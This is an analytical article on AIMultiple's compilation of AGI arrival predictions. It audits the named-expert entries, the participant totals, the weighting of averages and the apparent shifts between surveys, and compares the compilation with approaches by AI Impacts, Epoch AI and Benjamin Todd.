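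The November 2026 edition's list of individuals gives a date of 2040 for Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. In 2021 a reader pointed out that Winston seemed to be joking, and quoted the source. Winston had said that people had been predicting human-level intelligence "in 20 years" for 50 years, and that he was fine with that because it would eventually be true. He offered 20 years as his own estimate only if he had to answer "with a knife at my throat". Dilmegani replied, "We should have read the source more carefully", and reworded the entry to say that the date is hard to estimate, but kept 2040.

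Ray Kurzweil has made two well-known predictions, human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and *AGI Predicted Dates*, a list on a personal course website, gives both. Dilmegani uses 2045 although his chart is labeled as a timeline of AGI, which makes Kurzweil's AGI prediction look 16 years later than it is. The May 2025 edition listed 2032 as Kurzweil's newer prediction and 2045 as his earlier one, but by November 2026 only 2045 remained.

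Other entries drop the speaker's hedges. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, said "possibly as early as 2030", but the compilation lists "by 2030", which turns the earliest date he thought possible into a deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted in 2023 that he predicted 5 to 20 years "without much confidence" and might be totally wrong. According to the November edition, he "found" that AGI could take 5 to 20 years, which makes his prediction sound like the result of a study. Jensen Huang's 2029 date is for AI matching people on any test, a narrower achievement than AGI.

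The entries for the heads of the three leading AI companies have changed the most. The April 2024 edition listed none of them.

| Person | May 2025 edition | November 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By 2035 | By the end of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By 2026 | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By 2035 | 2028–2029 |

Altman's two entries give dates nine years apart, but they are about different things. The 2035 date comes from a 2024 blog post in which he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then would be in 2032, and four thousand in 2035. The newer entry is about an internal system that he would call AGI under OpenAI's definition, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. That entry doesn't conflict with Polymarket's 9%, since OpenAI could have such a system by the end of 2026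 without announcing it.

Amodei's predicted date for AGI moved later by one year. Hassabis's moved earlier in two steps. In January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal he expected it in two to three years. The size of his shift since 2025 is uncertain because his earlier estimate may have been a range. *AGI Predicted Dates* lists him at 2030, based on an estimate of 5 to 10 years. Dilmegani's date of 2035 would fit the late end of that range.

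Dilmegani calls the 14 people some of the most prominent in the field but gives no rule for choosing them. The April 2024 edition had dates for four people, from 2030 to 2050, and mentioned Hinton separately. By May 2025 Dilmegani had added seven more people. Six of them run or invest in AI companies and had dates of 2035 or earlier, so adding them would have made the list more optimistic even if nobody already on it had changed their mind.

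Skeptics who give no date can't affect an average. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that scaling up large language models will not produce human-level intelligence. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, agrees. Dilmegani reports their views in the text but has no year to plot for them. The same is true of the 76% of respondents in the 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI.

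### Are company leaders too optimistic?

Dilmegani points out that the entrepreneurs have an interest in publicity for AI. This is a good reason to check their predictions, but it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. The entrepreneurs also see their companies' newest systems before outsiders do.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly. Developments they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

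Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which the compilation does not include, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who also made forecasts for the LEAP panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panelists', but AI reached 94% by September.

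Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so his findings support his position, though he marks many of his own forecasts as too slow. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This matters for surveys that define the milestone by jobs or paid tasks, because fast progress on benchmarks may not carry over to most work.

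Nobody has been able to score the AGI dates this way, and an error that is small over six months could be much larger over several years. If Hassabis's estimate of two to three years were off by as much as the short-term predictions, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Even 2035 is 15 years before the LEAP experts' median of 2050.

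## How the predictions are counted and averaged

AIMultiple does not show how it calculates its totals, but a reader can reconstruct most of them from the participant numbers on the page. This reconstruction suggests that the totals include many people who never gave a date for AGI and count some people more than once. The averages on the chart are harder to check because the page does not give the weights used to calculate them.

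### Rebuilding the totals

In April 2024, AIMultiple described five surveys with 21, 550, 352, 738 and 32 participants. These add up to 1,693, which AIMultiple gave as "around 1700". In May 2025, Dilmegani reported 5,288 survey participants and 3,290 predictions from Metaculus. With the 12 named people, the total is 8,590.

| Edition | Surveys | Forecasting sites and teams | Named people | Sum | Total claimed |
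|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1,693 | – | – | 1,693 | 1,700 |
| May 2025 | 5,288 | 3,290 | 12 | 8,590 | 8,590 |
| February 2026 | 4,932 | 4,867 | 15 | 9,814 | 9,800 |
| November 2026 | Over 6,000 | 3,900 | 18 | Over 9,918 | 10,000 |

The survey figure for May 2025, 5,288, does not match the number of participants in the surveys described in that edition. Those surveys had 5,407 participants, or 4,932 without the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) survey, which did not ask for a date. The page also refers to 15 surveys in one place, 10 in another and five in a third, so Dilmegani may have counted some that he did not describe.

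The February 2026 edition, copied in Longterm Wiki's *AGI/Singularity Timing*, refers to eight surveys. The eight dated surveys from the previous May add up to 4,932. The rest of the total appears to consist of 1,100 Manifold users, eight Samotsvety forecasters, 3,759 answers on Metaculus and 15 named people. AIMultiple's note on methods still gave the old Metaculus figure of 3,290, which would lower the sum from 9,814 to 9,345.

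For November 2026, Dilmegani claims more than 6,000 "AI researchers and experts". By his figures, the nine dated surveys he lists had 5,137 expert participants. Adding the AAAI respondents and LEAP's superforecasters brings this to 5,664. To pass 6,000 using only groups named on the page, he would also have to count the 601 members of the public who answered LEAP's questions. The difference could also come from surveys he counted but did not describe.

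His figure of 3,900 predictions from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus is also odd. The three Metaculus questions with 2026 forecasts have about 3,880 answers in total, and adding the 1,100 Manifold users would bring the count to about 4,980.

Correcting the number of Müller and Bostrom's respondents from 550 to 170 lowers any total that includes them by 380. The April 2024 total falls by more than a fifth, to 1,313. The correction matters much less in later editions because their totals are much larger. For instance, the February 2026 total falls to 9,434.

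### Predictions, people and dates

Many of the predictions come from the same people. The May 2025 figure for Metaculus is the total number of answers to four questions, which received 172, 81, 1,563 and 1,474. A user who answered all four questions is counted four times, so as few as 1,563 people could have given the 3,290 answers. Counting answers is reasonable for a total of "predictions", but it makes the evidence look broader than it is. Live Science described the whole collection as "thousands of expert opinions", although 38% of it came from a site that anyone can join.

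The compilation counts everyone who took part in a survey, including people who gave no date for AGI. AI Impacts assigned many of its questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short, and only 1,714 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey contributed to the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents finished the 2022 survey.

Replacing 2,778 with 1,714 and 550 with 170 reduces the November edition's total of 5,137 experts to 3,693. This total is probably still too high, because Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a random subset of questions in 2016. The surveys that the compilation describes therefore provide at most about 3,700 expert dates, well below the 6,000 a reader might expect.

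### How the weighted average works

Each point on the chart is a weighted average for one group and one year of predictions. If the entries give AGI dates y₁, y₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the formula is:

average date = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The page does not say what the weights are. The number of participants is the most natural guess. On that assumption, the two Metaculus forecasts that Dilmegani dated to 2022 in the May 2025 edition, 2029 from 172 people and 2035 from 81 people, combine as follows:

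(172 × 2029 + 81 × 2035) ÷ 253 ≈ 2031

One question was about a Turing test and the other was about top forecasters' opinions. The average, 2031, is not an answer to either question, and it is unclear what event it describes. With equal weights, the average would be 2032.

Because the average is weighted by participants, it can also move when nobody changes a forecast. For August 2026, the forecasts on the three Metaculus questions are 2028 (1,800 people), 2029 (180 people) and 2033 (1,900 people), and their weighted average is about 2030.5. If another 1,000 people joined the first question and its forecast stayed at 2028, the average would fall by half a year.

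Kalshi's 45% is also difficult to plot because it is a probability rather than a date. Converting it to a date requires an assumption about how the probability grows after 2030, and AIMultiple does not state one.

The weights hardly affect the survey averages. Dilmegani lists two surveys for 2019 and no more than one for any other year, and one of the 2019 surveys, Emerj's, has no single date. When a year has only one survey, its weight cancels out and the average is that survey's date. The mistaken figure of 550 participants therefore inflates the totals but should not move Müller and Bostrom's point on the chart. For the same reason, the line for scientists mostly connects individual surveys.

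Averaging dates has another weakness, which would remain even if AIMultiple published its weights. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, while another gives it 5% by 2050 and 50% by 2070. Their 50% dates average to 2050, but their average probability of AGI by 2050 is about 33%.

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, averaged probabilities instead of dates in a review of forecasting models. It published a weight for each model, labeled the weights as subjective, and kept the models separate from forecasts based on people's judgment. Three of the five models gave a 50% date of "after 2100" or "after 3000", which can't be included in an average of dates. Averaging the probabilities still worked and gave 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100. The same approach would let AIMultiple include people who think AGI may never arrive, if they gave probabilities.

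### Did scientists change their minds?

The chart's predicted year for AGI rises from 2045 in 2012 to 2068 in 2018, but the two points almost certainly measure different things. The first appears to be the midpoint of the range that Müller and Bostrom reported, and the second matches the 2018 survey. Ermut attributes the rise to researchers having learned how hard general intelligence is, but that explanation requires both points to measure the same thing.

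The choice of threshold is enough to produce the whole gap. The people who gave 2068 for 99% of paid tasks gave 2043 for 90%, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a median of 10 years, or 2028, for 50%. Müller and Bostrom asked about "most human professions", which is arguably closer to 90% than to 99%. If AIMultiple had used the 90% result, its line would have fallen from 2045 to 2043.

The samples also differed. More than 40% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from AGI conferences. In 2018, 27% of the complete responses came from a similar event, the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at this event expected earlier advances in AI than people at the other two conferences. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* surveyed other experts using Müller and Bostrom's definition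 and got dates more than 20 years later than theirs, so a change of sample might also explain most of the gap.

Some of the rise would have happened even if researchers had always predicted AGI would be the same number of years away. The chart shows calendar years, so if a group answered "in 33 years" in both 2012 and 2018, its prediction would move from 2045 to 2051.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for part of the period. They reanalyzed the 2016 survey with the method they used for their own 2019 survey. The 50% date was 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey, which is not a significant difference, although the definitions were not identical. Researchers had become much more optimistic about some tasks. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. This evidence does not fit well with Ermut's account,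 but it does not show whether researchers changed their minds between 2012 and 2016.

### How much of the later shortening is real?

The surveys' predicted dates fall from 2068 in 2018 to 2047 in 2023, a drop of 21 years. The three AI Impacts surveys, which asked nearly the same question each time, show a drop of 14 years between 2016 and 2023, which supports about two-thirds of that decline.

The decline also starts later in the matched surveys than on the chart. On the chart, it seems to begin in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues' result of 2060 follows Gruetzemacher's 2068. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date barely moved for six years, then dropped by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

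Grace and colleagues found that the 13-year drop was statistically significant among respondents who received the fixed-probability version of the question. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

Researchers clearly became more optimistic between 2022 and 2023, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the question. The predicted date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. For 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay, the average shift was only one year, and the dates for 11 of them moved later.

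In 2026, the experts in LEAP, the newest survey, gave a date of 2050, three years later than the 2047 of the 2023 survey. LEAP asked a different group a different question, which is a simpler explanation than the one Ermut's reasoning implies, that experts became more pessimistic between 2023 and 2026. Differences in groups and questions could also explain shifts in the direction that AIMultiple emphasizes.

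### From the averages to the headline

The November headline range, the late 2020s to early 2030s, is well before the page's own survey range of 2047 to 2061, and Dilmegani does not say how he arrived at it. Some simple averages, based on the dates and participant numbers in the compilation, show which choices could produce the headline range. Where the compilation gives a range, the averages use its midpoint.

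| Predictions included | Weights | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dated surveys, 2009–2026 | Participants | 2051 |
| Three Metaculus questions, August 2026 | Participants | 2030–2031 |
| 14 named people | Equal | 2033 |
| The surveys and Metaculus together | Participants | 2042 |
| LEAP and Metaculus only (both 2026) | Participants | 2031 |

These averages combine different milestones, so none of them is a sound forecast of AGI. But they show that the headline is not an average of all 10,000 predictions, which would fall in the early 2040s. Adding the named people to that average makes no visible difference because there are so few of them. Correcting 550 to 170 moves the survey average later by less than a year.

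Leaving out the surveys would bring the result into the headline range. So would using only predictions from 2026 and weighting them by number of participants, because 3,880 Metaculus answers would then outnumber 205 LEAP experts by 19 to one. Preferring recent predictions is sensible, but letting the more popular source decide the result is harder to justify, especially since Metaculus users, unlike LEAP's experts, can be counted several times.

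### Two other ways to handle the same evidence

AI Impacts faced a similar problem with an older list of public predictions about human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had commissioned the list. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how AI Impacts cleaned it. The list shrank from 95 entries to 65, even though AI Impacts also added some that were missing.

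AI Impacts removed summaries of large surveys because it considered a survey median too different from one person's public prediction. It also deleted entries that seemed to duplicate data from another source, predictions that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. The cleaning moved the mean date from 2040 to 2046 and left the median at 2030. AIMultiple plots means, which are more sensitive than medians to this kind of editing.

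Some of these rules would affect the compilation. Its November edition describes an August 2025 MIT report that combines existing forecasts and gives a date of around 2047 for machines surpassing people at all economically valuable tasks. This seems to be the 2023 AI Impacts result again, though it is unclear whether Dilmegani counts it separately. He also gives two predictions that Demis Hassabis made in the same year. The guess about top forecasters' opinions would probably not qualify.

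AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The survey dates were roughly a decade later, though the differences ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. One likely reason is that people with surprising views or strong agendas are more eager to make public predictions, while surveys also reach people who wouldn't otherwise make one. In the compilation, the surveys and the named people differ by about 18 years. If the pattern still holds, around half of that gap could come from who chooses to speak, but the comparison is old and rough.

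Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of AGI forecasts covers much of the same evidence as the compilation but does not calculate a combined date. He considers five groups separately: leaders of AI companies, AI researchers in general, Metaculus users, superforecasters and Samotsvety. For each group, he asks what its members know and how they came to be in it. Researchers, for example, understand the technology but are not trained forecasters. The superforecasters have good records of predicting political events, but they made their AGI predictions in 2022, before ChatGPT, and lacked expertise in AI.

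Todd concludes that every group's estimates had shortened and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, but that no group was reliable enough to settle the question. This conclusion is less convenient than a single date, and his judgments about each group are open to dispute, but readers can see where the groups disagree and decide which to trust. AIMultiple's chart partly allows the same comparison with its three separate lines.

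### What AIMultiple makes easy to check

Most of the problems described here are visible only because AIMultiple publishes so much detail, far more than many of the news articles about its compilation. The November edition has 60 numbered references, most with enough information to find the original survey, forecasting question or interview. It also gives participant numbers for nearly every survey and Metaculus question.

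AIMultiple also corrects mistakes, including the 2023 survey's date and the years of the Metaculus forecasts, and its staff answer some readers' questions in public. Dilmegani includes evidence against his headline, such as a list of past predictions that proved too optimistic. The list includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

If the downloadable data lists the source, milestone, number of participants and weight for each of the 274 points, readers can recalculate the chart without any entries they think don't belong. The README in the download may already explain the weights, but most visitors will see only the chart and the answer at the top of the page.
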